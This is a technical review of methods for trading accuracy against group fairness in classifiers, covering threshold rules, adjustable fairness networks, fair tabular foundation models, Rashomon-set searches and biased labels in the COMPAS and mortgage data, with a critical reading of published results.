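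Under a fairness constraint, the best rule can select people below a group's threshold instead of above it. If a treatment helps sick patients and harms healthy ones, and fairness means equal average benefit, the best rule in Wilms and Heitz's simulated population treats the members of one group who are least likely to be sick. Making bad decisions for the better-off group is sometimes the way to equalize benefit with the smallest loss. When fairness means equal rates of positive predictions, or equal false positive rates alone, the best rule selects people above the threshold in each group.

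They also compared thresholds with PF-SMG, which trains a linear model by following the gradients of accuracy and fairness together. On Adult, they fitted a logistic regression that didn't use the protected attribute to 5,000 people, tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds on 40,222 others, and kept the undominated pairs. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. The thresholds' frontier clearly dominates that of PF-SMG.

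Access to group membership does not explain the whole difference. At the point of highest accuracy, both methods should use a threshold of 0.5 for everybody, yet PF-SMG was still less accurate. Wilms and Heitz attribute this to a blurred threshold, meaning that PF-SMG labels some people below 0.5 positive and some above it negative. But they sort people by their own model's probabilities, and a sharp threshold on PF-SMG's score would also look blurred on that scale. They also chose their threshold pairs on the test data, which makes their curve look better than it should, though probably not by much with 40,000 people.

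At a disparity of 0.05, PF-SMG had in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other. It had no access to the protected attribute, but other features contained enough information about group membership. Fairness training and explicit thresholds may therefore produce much the same decisions, and Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law can sensibly treat them differently.

The frontier of a particular model's scores is still only an inner limit, since better scores would enlarge every group's region $D_s$. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, He and colleagues look for the outer limit, the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach on a given data distribution with fairness gaps of at most $r$. Accuracy and the usual gaps depend only on four rates in each group (true and false positives, true and false negatives), so with two groups, the search over all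 possible classifiers becomes a linear program with eight variables.

On its own, that program has a useless solution because nothing in its eight variables rules out a perfect classifier. It is hard to describe which combinations of rates a classifier can actually achieve on the data. The ROC regions describe them exactly for a single model, but across all classifiers they depend on how much the features reveal about the label in each group. Sharma, Koç and colleagues' soft-label curves for Adult estimate the same kind of limit over all classifiers.

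### From four groups to thousands of subgroups

Cruz and Hardt tested five fairness methods, which did not include the subgroup algorithm. A survey that Wang and colleagues cite counted 341 methods, although far fewer have usable public code. All the groups in Cruz and Hardt's study were disjoint and came from one attribute. Their smallest dataset was more than 20 times the size of the largest of the four that Kearns and colleagues used.

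Thresholds also require the decision maker to know each person's group at the time of the decision. A lender may not have that information, and the law may forbid its use. The reduction needs the protected attribute only during training, which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* names as an advantage. The paper's experiments did not measure this advantage, because Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the protected attribute as a feature to keep the comparison fair.

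In principle, thresholds can handle overlapping subgroups. Everyone with the same combination of protected attribute values belongs to exactly the same subgroups, and the false positive rate of any subgroup is a weighted average over the combinations inside it. γ is therefore a function of the rates in the separate combinations, and Wilms and Heitz's theorem applies to it directly. The best classifier for any limit on γ has one threshold per combination. The linear program extends as well. Treat each combination $s$ as a group, write $\bar u$ for the overall false positive rate, drop the limits on pairwise gaps, and add for every subgroup $g$ the constraint

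$$\Big|\sum_{s \in g} \alpha_s (u_s - \bar u)\Big| \le \gamma.$$

Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 combinations, 32 variables and 1,882 linear threshold rules, which an ordinary solver can handle easily. Cruz and Hardt did not try this, but it looks like a serious alternative to the subgroup algorithm on a census dataset with a million rows. It would avoid that algorithm's search for the worst subgroup and its uncertain convergence.

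Setting a separate threshold for each combination of protected attributes fails on Communities and Crime. Even with the 18 attributes reduced to yes-or-no values, the 1,994 communities fall into 1,180 combinations. When a combination contains only one community, its threshold just sets that community's label. With the original continuous attributes, nearly every community would have its own combination, and a new community would have no threshold.

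A method for such data has to share information between combinations of protected attributes, and the linear classifiers in the subgroup algorithm do this implicitly. A linear threshold rule over all the features in effect applies a cut-off to the unprotected features and shifts it according to the protected ones. The shift for blue men is the shift for being blue plus the shift for being a man, so eighteen attributes require 18 weights instead of 262,144 separate thresholds. However, a single linear rule cannot move the threshold in one direction for blue men and green women and in the other for everybody else, which is one reason the subgroup algorithm has to mix many linear rules.

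The case for postprocessing is also weakest with linear scores. The 2016 theorem requires scores close to the true probabilities, and those from a linear model trained on 2,000 rows may be far from them. The most accurate linear classifier can then be a poor starting point for a fair one, and training with the fairness constraint may find a classifier that no choice of thresholds would recover.

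## One model, many trade-offs: adjustable classifiers and tabular foundation models

A developer can trace a whole frontier from one trained model by varying its group-specific thresholds. Fairness training usually requires a new model for each point on the frontier, because the weight on fairness is part of the training loss. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2020) plots 1,500 candidate models and discards the dominated ones to draw a curve. Several newer methods get the curve from a single training run.

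### Making the fairness weight adjustable

The most direct solution is to give the network the weight $\lambda$ as an input. YOTO ("You Only Train Once"), as described in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026), uses a small second network to turn $\lambda$ into a scale $a(\lambda)$ and a shift $b(\lambda)$ for each hidden feature $h$, which becomes $a(\lambda)h + b(\lambda)$. Training draws a new $\lambda$ at every step and minimizes the prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times the disparity. After training, a developer can set $\lambda$ freely. However, YOTO's developers found that a network had to be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones.

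Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, instead store two sets of weights, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, and predict with a blend of them:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\omega_1 + \alpha\,\omega_2.$$

For every batch of training rows, their method (YODO) draws $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 1 and minimizes the prediction loss plus $\alpha$ times the disparity. It scales the gradient by $1-\alpha$ when updating $\omega_1$ and by $\alpha$ when updating $\omega_2$, so batches that put little weight on fairness mainly train $\omega_1$ and those that put a lot mainly train $\omega_2$. The two sets have to be trained together, because when Han and colleagues trained them separately and blended them afterwards, the model halfway between them had a high error.

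The disparity in the loss is the difference between two groups' average scores, which only loosely approximates the difference in their rates of positive labels. If everyone in one group scores 0.4, and half of the other group scores 0.1 and half 0.7, both groups average 0.4, but at a threshold of 0.5 nobody in the first group gets a positive label and half of the second group does.

Han and colleagues compared YODO with 20 separately trained networks per curve on Adult, on a larger census dataset (KDD Census), and on the ACS income and employment tasks. The curves mostly coincide. On ACS employment, YODO trained in 4.25 seconds and an ordinary network in 3.53, so 100 levels of fairness would take 4.25 seconds instead of 353. (The abstract swaps the two figures.)

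On Adult and KDD Census, YODO had both lower error and lower disparity than the unconstrained network. Han and colleagues attribute this to the larger space of weights that YODO searches. But all the networks trained for only two passes over these datasets, fewer than 200 updates on Adult, so the unconstrained network may have needed more training.

They also report that postprocessing gives a less smooth curve with a narrower range. But they tried group thresholds only in steps of 0.05, and a coarse grid alone makes the curve ragged. Cruz and Hardt's linear program has no such grid. YODO's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need a person's group membership as an input at the time of the decision.

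### Hypervolume: one number for a whole curve

To rank whole curves, researchers often use the hypervolume, the area of the plot that a method's models dominate. La Cava and Moore's area score is a measure of this kind. Rescale accuracy and disparity to run from 0 to 1, and choose a reference point $r$ in the bad corner, where accuracy is low and disparity high. Each model $q_i$ spans a rectangle with $r$, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together:

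$$HV = \text{area}\Big(\bigcup_i\, [r, q_i]\Big).$$

Suppose $r$ has an accuracy of 0 and a disparity of 1. A model with accuracy 0.9 and disparity 0.5 covers an area of 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, and one with accuracy 0.5 and disparity 0.1 covers 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45. The two areas overlap by 0.25, so the hypervolume is 0.65. Random mixtures of the two models would fill in the line between them and raise the hypervolume to 0.73 without more training, so the score rewards a dense set of points as well as good ones. The score also depends on which methods are compared, because their best and worst results set the scale. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable.

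A method can also score well by producing a few excellent models, even if its other settings produce very poor ones. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore add an inverted hypervolume, which measures the area covered by rectangles drawn from the corner with the lowest error and unfairness to each model. A model with high error and high unfairness makes this area large, so lower values are better.

### Postprocessing with better features

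Sakata and Fukuchi's own method, GFB, trains a network specifically so that thresholds will work well on its scores. Let $\eta$ be a person's probability of being truly positive, given the network's features. Under exact fairness, the threshold for that person's group is $\kappa(0)$. Allowing a disparity of $\delta$ moves it back toward 0.5, to $\kappa(\delta)$, and accuracy becomes

$$Acc(\delta) = Acc(0) + E\big[\,|2\eta-1|\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\eta \text{ between } \kappa(0) \text{ and } \kappa(\delta)\}\big].$$

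If the fairest threshold is 0.70, relaxing it to 0.68 changes the label of a person with a score of 0.69, which adds 0.38 correct decisions on average. A person with a score of 0.51 changes label last and adds only 0.02. GFB's training therefore pulls scores between 0.5 and the fairest threshold toward that threshold, so that a small relaxation recovers a lot of accuracy. The formula does not keep $Acc(0)$, the accuracy under exact fairness, from falling, so the training loss also includes an ordinary prediction term.

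The experiments on Adult and COMPAS measured demographic parity between two groups, with ten settings per method and five runs. FairBayes is a plain postprocessing method, while EPO and FairBiNN train a new model for every setting.

| | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, hypervolume | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Adult, inverted | 0.480 | 0.351 | 0.431 | 0.253 | 0.251 |
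| COMPAS, hypervolume | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 |
| COMPAS, inverted | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.366 | 0.172 | 0.140 |

On Adult, FairBayes, a plain postprocessing method, has nearly as high a hypervolume as GFB. Both scores have a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the published quartiles imply that FairBayes won at least one of the five runs. On COMPAS, GFB has a clearer lead over FairBayes, but FairBiNN has the highest hypervolume. YOTO has the lowest hypervolume on both datasets.

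Training GFB on Adult took 107 seconds, and changing the fairness level afterwards took about 0.02 seconds. EPO needed 115 seconds for every point. Unlike YODO, GFB uses the protected attribute for each prediction.

### Tabular foundation models

The tabular classifiers in these experiments used features from TARTE, a pretrained network. Tabular foundation models go further and are pretrained on a huge number of tables to do the whole prediction. For a new table, the user supplies labelled rows, called the context, and the rows to predict. The network fills in the missing labels in one pass, without changing its weights. TabPFN and TabICL learn from synthetic tables generated by random causal models, and TabDPT learns from real ones.

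When a tabular foundation model is used without training on the new table, a developer has no loss to add a fairness penalty to. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) changed the context instead. Their best method trains a classifier to guess each person's protected attribute, then keeps only the context rows where the guess is uncertain. With TabPFN on Adult, this cut the gap in positive predictions from 17.0 to 5.5 points and lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 82.1%. Reaching the same gap by random replacement would have lowered accuracy to about 79%. Developers can adjust the trade-off by changing a parameter of the uncertainty test, without retraining the foundation model.

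The correlation remover, which subtracts the part of each feature that a linear rule can predict from the protected attribute, nearly doubled the gap on ACSIncome instead of reducing it. TabPFN could then reconstruct gender with 100% accuracy, probably because the method shifts each feature by a different constant for men and women. Whole-number ages, for example, end up with different decimals for men and women, which a flexible model can use to infer gender. Transforming only the context rows avoided the leak.

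*FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) changes the pretraining. It generates each synthetic table with a binary protected attribute that influences the other columns, then generates the outcomes again with that influence removed. The network learns to predict the fair outcomes from the biased table. This targets causal fairness, meaning that the prediction for a person should be the same if their protected attribute were different. The result is a single model with no way to adjust the trade-off.

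### A fairness weight in pretraining

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, pretrain for group fairness and include an adjustable weight. For every synthetic table, their method (FairTFM) picks a random column, removes it from the features and treats it as the protected attribute. One part of the network predicts the label $y$ and another predicts the protected attribute $s$, both from a shared internal representation. The loss is

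$$L = CE(\hat y, y) + \lambda\, CE(\hat s, s),$$

where $CE$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. Between the shared representation and the part that predicts $s$, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient. The predictor of $s$ gets better at its task while the representation changes to make that task harder, in effect minimizing $CE(\hat y,y) - \lambda\, CE(\hat s,s)$. On ACSIncome in Alabama, the reversal worked as intended. With $\lambda = 25$, a separate classifier could hardly recover the protected attribute from the representation (an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance).

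This penalizes all information about the protected attribute, including information that comes only from different base rates, so it pushes toward demographic parity more than toward equalized odds.

The weight $\lambda$ acts only during pretraining, so each value needs its own run. The model from one run can be used on every later table, but the published frontier combines several runs and checkpoints saved during them. Choosing among these for a new table would require validation data.

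The main test has 120 tasks, one for each combination of five ACS prediction problems, eight US states and three protected attributes (gender, race and age, each with two values). The baselines include ordinary learners and the newest unconstrained foundation models, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5. The table shows averages over all tasks, using FairTFM's final checkpoints.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions (± standard deviation) | Equalized odds gap | Gap in true positive rates |
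|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.771 | 0.120 ± 0.11 | 0.140 | 0.096 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 0.770 | 0.121 ± 0.12 | 0.145 | 0.098 |
| Random forest | 0.745 | 0.113 ± 0.11 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.744 | 0.116 ± 0.11 | 0.144 | 0.097 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.107 ± 0.12 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.077 ± 0.13 | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 0.711 | 0.063 ± 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.051 |
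| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.059 ± 0.14 | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| FairPFN | 0.690 | 0.043 ± 0.07 | 0.078 | 0.069 |

TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5 are the most accurate models and among the least fair. However, the ordinary learners are only slightly fairer, and they are two to four points less accurate.

### Eight points from one end to the other

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues describe the frontier as nearly linear. Accuracy is 8.3 points lower with FairTFM at $\lambda = 25$ than with TabICLv2, and the gap in positive predictions is roughly half as large.

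Part of that loss comes from using a weaker network rather than from reducing unfairness. FairTFM uses nanoTabPFN, a small six-layer network pretrained on tables of 150 rows and six features. On ten tasks, plain nanoTabPFN and FairTFM with $\lambda = 0.7$ were about equally accurate, and FairTFM had smaller gaps. The weaker network therefore probably accounts for much of the first four points.

As on Law School, when the frontier is straight, randomly mixing predictions from its two ends would give nearly the same trade-offs. A mixture could also use FairPFN for 74% of predictions and TabICLv2 for the rest, which would give an accuracy of 0.711 and a gap in positive predictions of at most 0.063, matching FairTFM with $\lambda = 10$. FairTFM does better on equalized odds, with a gap of 0.076, while the mixture's gap is only guaranteed to be at most 0.094. Even replacing half of TabICLv2's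 predictions with the more common label would match the fair end of the frontier on accuracy and the gap in positive predictions, if that label is correct at least 61% of the time on average.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* reports that FairTFM has points that dominate FairPFN on every fairness measure. This result depends on picking earlier checkpoints, since no final checkpoint matches FairPFN's gap of 0.043. FairPFN is also at a disadvantage on accuracy because it is designed to predict outcomes without the protected attribute's influence, but the test labels still contain that influence.

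The comparison omits the most obvious competitor, TabICLv2 with group-specific thresholds. Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that it would be hard to outperform when the decision maker knows each person's group.

### What an average over tasks can hide

The average frontier can be straight even if no single task's frontier is. Suppose that on each task the model stays unfair until $\lambda$ passes a threshold, which varies by task, and then loses eight points of accuracy and its whole gap at once. As $\lambda$ rises, the model switches on more tasks, and the average moves along a straight line, although no single task has a point between the two extremes.

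The standard deviations suggest that FairTFM's effect varies widely between tasks. The paper describes them as covering three random seeds, but a spread of 0.05 in average accuracy is far too large for that, so they presumably include differences between tasks. With $\lambda = 25$, FairTFM's gap in positive predictions averages 0.059 with a standard deviation of 0.14, which would fit a gap of 39 points on 15% of tasks and none on the rest. The root mean square gap, which gives large gaps more weight, falls only from 0.163 for TabICLv2 to 0.152 for FairTFM, compared with 0.082 for FairPFN. FairTFM may therefore remove many moderate gaps but leave, or even widen, some of the largest.

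Results for single datasets vary in the same way. On ACSIncome in Alabama, FairTFM matched or beat the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues on equalized odds for gender, but the reduction did better for age. On ACSPublicCoverage and a diabetes dataset, Kenfack and colleagues (2025) found small gaps before intervening, and their interventions lowered accuracy without reliably improving fairness.

Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, call the fairness gains of unmodified TabPFN "moderate and inconsistent". With small training samples, its equalized odds gap on a heart disease dataset was 0.04, compared with 0.18 for logistic regression. On the Law School dataset, its gap was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for logistic regression and 0.33 for a random forest.

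Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues also tested 12 tasks from older datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and Law School. FairTFM with $\lambda = 25$ had an average gap in positive predictions of 0.011 and an accuracy of 0.708, compared with 0.101 and 0.796 for TabICLv2. However, the standard deviation reported with the 0.011 is 0.10, and 36 non-negative gaps (12 tasks with three seeds each) with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 0.07. If the average includes negative differences that cancel positive ones, the true average gap is larger than 0.011.

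The reduction was a weak baseline on these tasks. With XGBoost as its learner, its gap stayed between 0.062 and 0.072 whether the allowed violation was 0.01 or 0.90. A limit of 0.90 permits almost any disparity, so the gap there should have been close to unconstrained XGBoost's 0.100. The experiment apparently never loosened the constraint, so the reduction effectively gives one point, with an accuracy of about 0.777, rather than a curve. FairTFM with $\lambda = 0.7$ had a smaller gap (0.049) but a lower accuracy (0.752), so neither dominates.

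### No tests on intersecting subgroups

All these experiments measure disparity for one protected attribute at a time. Han and colleagues plot gender and race separately, and Liu and colleagues average the two. Sakata and Fukuchi leave intersections to future work. Their method finds both groups' thresholds by searching over a single number, which works only with two groups.

FairTFM might be easier to extend, since its pretraining already splits some columns into several categories. A user could combine race and gender into one column with a category for each combination. If the representation held no information about that column, every subgroup defined by race and gender would have the same rate of positive predictions. Removing information about race and gender separately would still allow fairness gerrymandering. Communities and Crime, though, has too few communities for so many combinations,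 so a combined column would fail there for the same reason as separate thresholds.

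## Cases where the measured cost is small or misleading

A developer can also choose how much extra error to accept, then use the frontier to find how much disparity that can remove. US companies have a legal reason to do this, as Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*. A lender, landlord or employer whose decisions favour some groups can defend those decisions as a business necessity, but loses that defence if somebody finds a less discriminatory system that meets the same business need. Executive Order 14281 tells federal agencies to give such cases low priority, though Dai and colleagues consider the law itself unchanged.

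### What half a point of error can buy

Researchers call the set of models whose accuracy is within a tolerance ε of the best the Rashomon set. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ is truly positive. Changing the label that the most accurate classifier gives this person adds $|2p_i-1|$ to the expected number of mistakes. Dai and colleagues describe any other model by the labels it changes, with $\theta_i=1$ for a changed label and 0 otherwise. Among $N$ people, a model belongs to the set if

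$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \theta_i\,|2p_i-1| \le \varepsilon.$$

Finding the fairest model in the set is then a packing problem. Each changed label uses some of the tolerance and closes some of the gap between two groups, so the method first changes the labels that close the most of the gap per expected mistake. For false positive rates, changing one label moves a group's rate by $1-p_i$ divided by the expected number of people in the group whose true label is negative.

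Suppose both groups have the same number of actual negatives. In the group with the higher false positive rate, withdrawing a positive prediction from someone with a 55% chance of being positive removes 0.45 expected false positives. Giving a positive prediction to someone with a 45% chance in the other group adds 0.55. Each change adds 0.10 expected errors, but the second narrows the gap more. The repair that adds the fewest errors therefore starts by creating more false positives in the group with the lower rate.

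Dai and colleagues estimated the probabilities with logistic regression and treated them as the true ones. They give numerical results for gaps in positive predictions. For gaps in false positive rates, they plot curves at tolerances up to two points and describe them as very similar to the curves for positive predictions. The table's accuracy for a constant label follows from the groups' sizes and base rates.

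| Dataset | Rows | Groups | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, constant label | Error added to equalize positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loan risk) | 1,000 | Men and women | 73.7% | 70.0% | 0.4 points |
| Adult | 46,443 | Men and women | 84.4% | 75.5% | Just over 2 points |
| Heritage Health (a hospital stay that year) | 184,308 | Over 60 and younger | 86.2% | 85.8% | Under 0.5 points |

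The result on Health is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody will go to hospital is only 0.4 points less accurate than the logistic regression, so equalizing rates was bound to lose little accuracy. Dai and colleagues got similar results with boosted trees, which are 88.8% accurate on Health, three points better than that constant prediction. Repeating the test with boosted trees adds little on German Credit, where they were less accurate (69.4%) than a constant label. Adult is the most informative case, because equalizing rates there adds about a quarter of the error that a constant label would.

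Many decisions can also change even when error rises only slightly. On German Credit, the model that removes the gap of about 15 points changes the labels of 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. In a group of 1,000 people, about 59 labels change, and the expected number of mistakes rises by four.

### Deliberate search against random choice

Most models in the Rashomon set are much less fair than this. Dai and colleagues drew 950 random models for each dataset and tolerance. On German Credit, the fairest of 40 random models would typically cut the gap by 46% at a tolerance of two points, whereas the deliberate search removed the gap at 0.4 points. On Health, random draws hardly reduced the gap.

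Sample size explains much of the difference, because random label changes cancel out more fully in a larger sample. At a tolerance of two points, a random model changes 12% of labels on German Credit, and chance moves the gap between men and women by roughly two points. On Health, it changes 5% of labels among 184 times as many people, and chance moves the gap by about a tenth of a point. Nearly all random models also use up the entire tolerance, so a random model has the full loss of accuracy and little of the gain in fairness.

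Developers retrain models rather than change labels at random, and retrained models differ more systematically. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that the highest and lowest disparate impact among retrained models often differed by about 20%, while their performance usually differed by less than 5%. In *Fairness and Sparsity Within Rashomon Sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) found that models within 1% of the best training accuracy included some that strongly favoured a protected group and others that clearly disadvantaged it. Requiring sparse models narrowed that range.

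Looking for fairness can improve accuracy. In *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some of the most accurate models came from disparity-mitigation methods, and the same was true on three of Cruz and Hardt's five census tasks. But a model picked from many candidates because it is fair may be fair only by chance. Globus-Harris and Garg warn in *Reimagining Meaningful Model Multiplicity* that searching the Rashomon set takes a lot of computation and does not easily give guarantees for new data.

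None of this lowers the true frontier. A deliberate search moves a developer from a dominated model to the frontier, or along it. The figures from Dai and colleagues estimate where the frontier lies for one attribute with two values, and ordinary training may not be able to produce the labels needed to reach it. They also don't show how much accuracy is lost when γ is near zero over many subgroups. When subgroups overlap, changing one label can narrow a gap for black people and widen one for women, so ranking people by a single ratio no longer works.

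### More data instead of a constraint

A developer whose model is far from the frontier may need better data more than a fairness constraint. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Irene Chen and two colleagues argued that developers should address unfairness by collecting data. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested a common version of that advice on intensive-care models whose developers can get more patient data only from other sources.

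One study used 12 hospitals from eICU, a US intensive-care database, each with more than 2,000 patient stays. For each hospital, it trained models on 1,000 patients and tested them on 400. It then added 1,000 patients from the same hospital or another one to the training data and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group. The study also used MIMIC-IV, the records of a Boston hospital, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as three separate sources. It measured accuracy within each group throughout, not false positive rates.

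Overall accuracy was a poor guide to subgroup accuracy. At hospital 458, adding patients from any source raised accuracy overall and for white and black patients, but nearly always lowered it for "Other" patients. At hospital 420, overall accuracy rose, but accuracy sometimes fell a lot for black and "Other" patients, even when the added patients came from the same hospital.

Sensible rules for choosing a source of added data also failed. Tan and colleagues found that a subgroup's gain was not significantly related to its share of the added data or to how similar the two hospitals' patients were. Adding more members of the subgroup did not reliably help either.

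Accuracy did track "mean discrepancy", the difference between the share of a subgroup that the model labels positive and the share that is truly positive. This relation is partly arithmetic, because a subgroup's discrepancy can never exceed its error. If a model wrongly labels a share $a$ of the subgroup positive and a share $b$ negative, its error is $a+b$ and its discrepancy is $|a-b|$.

Tan and colleagues also tried calibration, which adjusts a model's scores so that they match observed frequencies. They conclude that combining it with added data gives better best and worst cases, but the average changes in accuracy support this only for white patients:

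| Source added | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, without calibration | +4.2 points | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best, with calibration | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Worst, without calibration | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst, with calibration | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Much of this spread may be noise. On small test sets, the best and worst of a dozen sources would differ even if all the sources were equally useful. In MIMIC-IV, adding emergency patients lowered accuracy for black patients in urgent care by 4.2 points, but the urgent records contain only 17 black patients, so each patient accounts for almost six points of the group's accuracy. The figures for this comparison are also inconsistent. The gains for white and "Other" patients, who make up 94% of urgent admissions, imply an overall gain of about one point, but the reported overall change is a loss of 0.1 points.

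Adding patients from the same population does not change the true frontier, but on average it should bring a trained model closer to it. Adding patients from a different population can move the model toward the best classifier for that population instead. New features can lower the frontier but never raise it, because a classifier can always ignore an extra column. For example, if a blood test separates patients with a 50% risk into some at 10% and others at 90%, their expected error falls from 0.50 to 0.10. If most of these patients belong to a badly predicted group, the disparity is likely to shrink too. Tan and colleagues kept the features fixed, so their results are not evidence against collecting new ones.

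### Errors against a biased record

Every cost reported so far counts a prediction as an error if it differs from the recorded label. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that some of these labels are biased. Their example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for risk of reoffending. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, especially a violent one, but developers have data only on who is rearrested.

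If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests accurately will overstate their risk of offending relative to other people's. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which black people account for 29% of US drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. A fairness constraint could then lower accuracy on arrests while leaving accuracy on actual offending unchanged, or even improving it.

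Logistic regressions were trained on a dataset of 60,789 COMPAS scores, with fairness imposed by grid search, a variant of the reduction behind the marginal algorithm. Their predictions were then compared with two-year rearrest records for 1,244 people. Where a table cell has two numbers, the first is for black people and the second is for everybody else.

| Model | Correct predictions | Not rearrested (359 and 444) but labelled high risk | Rearrested (262 and 179) but labelled low risk |
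|---|---|---|---|
| Before demographic parity | 923 | 63 and 27 | 107 and 124 |
| After demographic parity | 820 | 2 and 1 | 250 and 171 |
| Before equalized odds | 952 | 96 and 45 | 62 and 89 |
| After equalized odds | 944 | 27 and 12 | 133 and 128 |

Imposing demographic parity here led to 103 more mistakes, an 8.3-point rise in error. The resulting model labels 1,221 of the 1,244 people low risk, which makes it almost a constant classifier. Before the constraint, 65% of black people and 87% of others had a low-risk label. Relabelling 136 black people from high to low risk at random would have closed that gap with only about 57 more mistakes, so much of the measured rise in error comes from a poor choice of model.

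Equalized odds added only eight mistakes, or 0.6 points of error. If "high risk" is the positive label and race the only protected attribute, γ fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Random replacement would have had to add about 8.5 points of error to achieve the same reduction. This supports the claim that unfairness can be reduced with little added error, even when error is measured against recorded rearrests.

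The model still falls well short of equalized odds. Among people who were rearrested, the share labelled low risk differs by 21 points between the two groups, down from 26. Overall error stayed nearly constant because 102 fewer people were wrongly labelled high risk, while 110 more people who were later rearrested were labelled low risk. Whether this change does little harm overall depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

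The measured loss of accuracy varies considerably with the choice of label. Under demographic parity, accuracy for black people fell by 23.5 points in a comparison that apparently used COMPAS's own scores as labels, and by 13 points when the labels were rearrests.

A mortgage study that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarize has the same problem. A fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates between black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 points, and lowered accuracy by about 3 points overall and 15 points for black applicants. But the labels were lenders' past decisions, so accuracy measured agreement with those decisions. The drop in accuracy does not show how many of the newly approved borrowers would have failed to repay.

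### How large should the correction be?

Knowing that a label is biased does not tell a developer how much to correct it. Suppose the records show 240 rearrests among 1,000 people in group A and 160 among 1,000 in group B. Two quite different histories fit these records:

| | Reoffended in A | Share rearrested | Reoffended in B | Share rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal policing | 300 | 80% | 300 | 53% |
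| Unequal offending | 300 | 80% | 200 | 80% |

Suppose the classifier must now give high-risk labels at equal rates, and it labels 300 people in each group high risk. It makes at least 200 mistakes when judged against the records, under either history. When judged against actual offending, it could make none if policing was unequal, but it makes at least 100 if offending was unequal. The data are not enough to tell which was unequal, so any estimate of how much accuracy the constraint really loses depends on an assumption about policing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a constraint could "overcorrect or undercorrect", but argue that it does not reduce public safety if it corrects by no more than the bias in arrests.

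Their estimate of bias cannot show how large the correction should be, because it measures a disparity in COMPAS's scores, not in arrests. They find that black people receive risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They also describe the comparison as controlling for criminal history, but the variables they list include no count of prior offences. The near-constant model is an implausible correction for racial bias in any case, since it also raised the share of other people labelled low risk from 87% to 99%.

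Equalized odds compares people with the same recorded label, so any bias in those labels carries over into the constraint. γ has the same weakness, because "truly negative" here means only that the police did not rearrest the person. A biased label therefore distorts both axes of the frontier, error and unfairness.

This objection changes what counts as an error, which a wider search or a new feature does not. The corrected cost is not necessarily zero. A developer without a better label can still report the cost under a range of assumptions. In the example, if 300 people in group A reoffended and the police rearrested 65% of reoffenders in group B, then about 246 people in group B reoffended, and equal labelling makes at least 54 mistakes.
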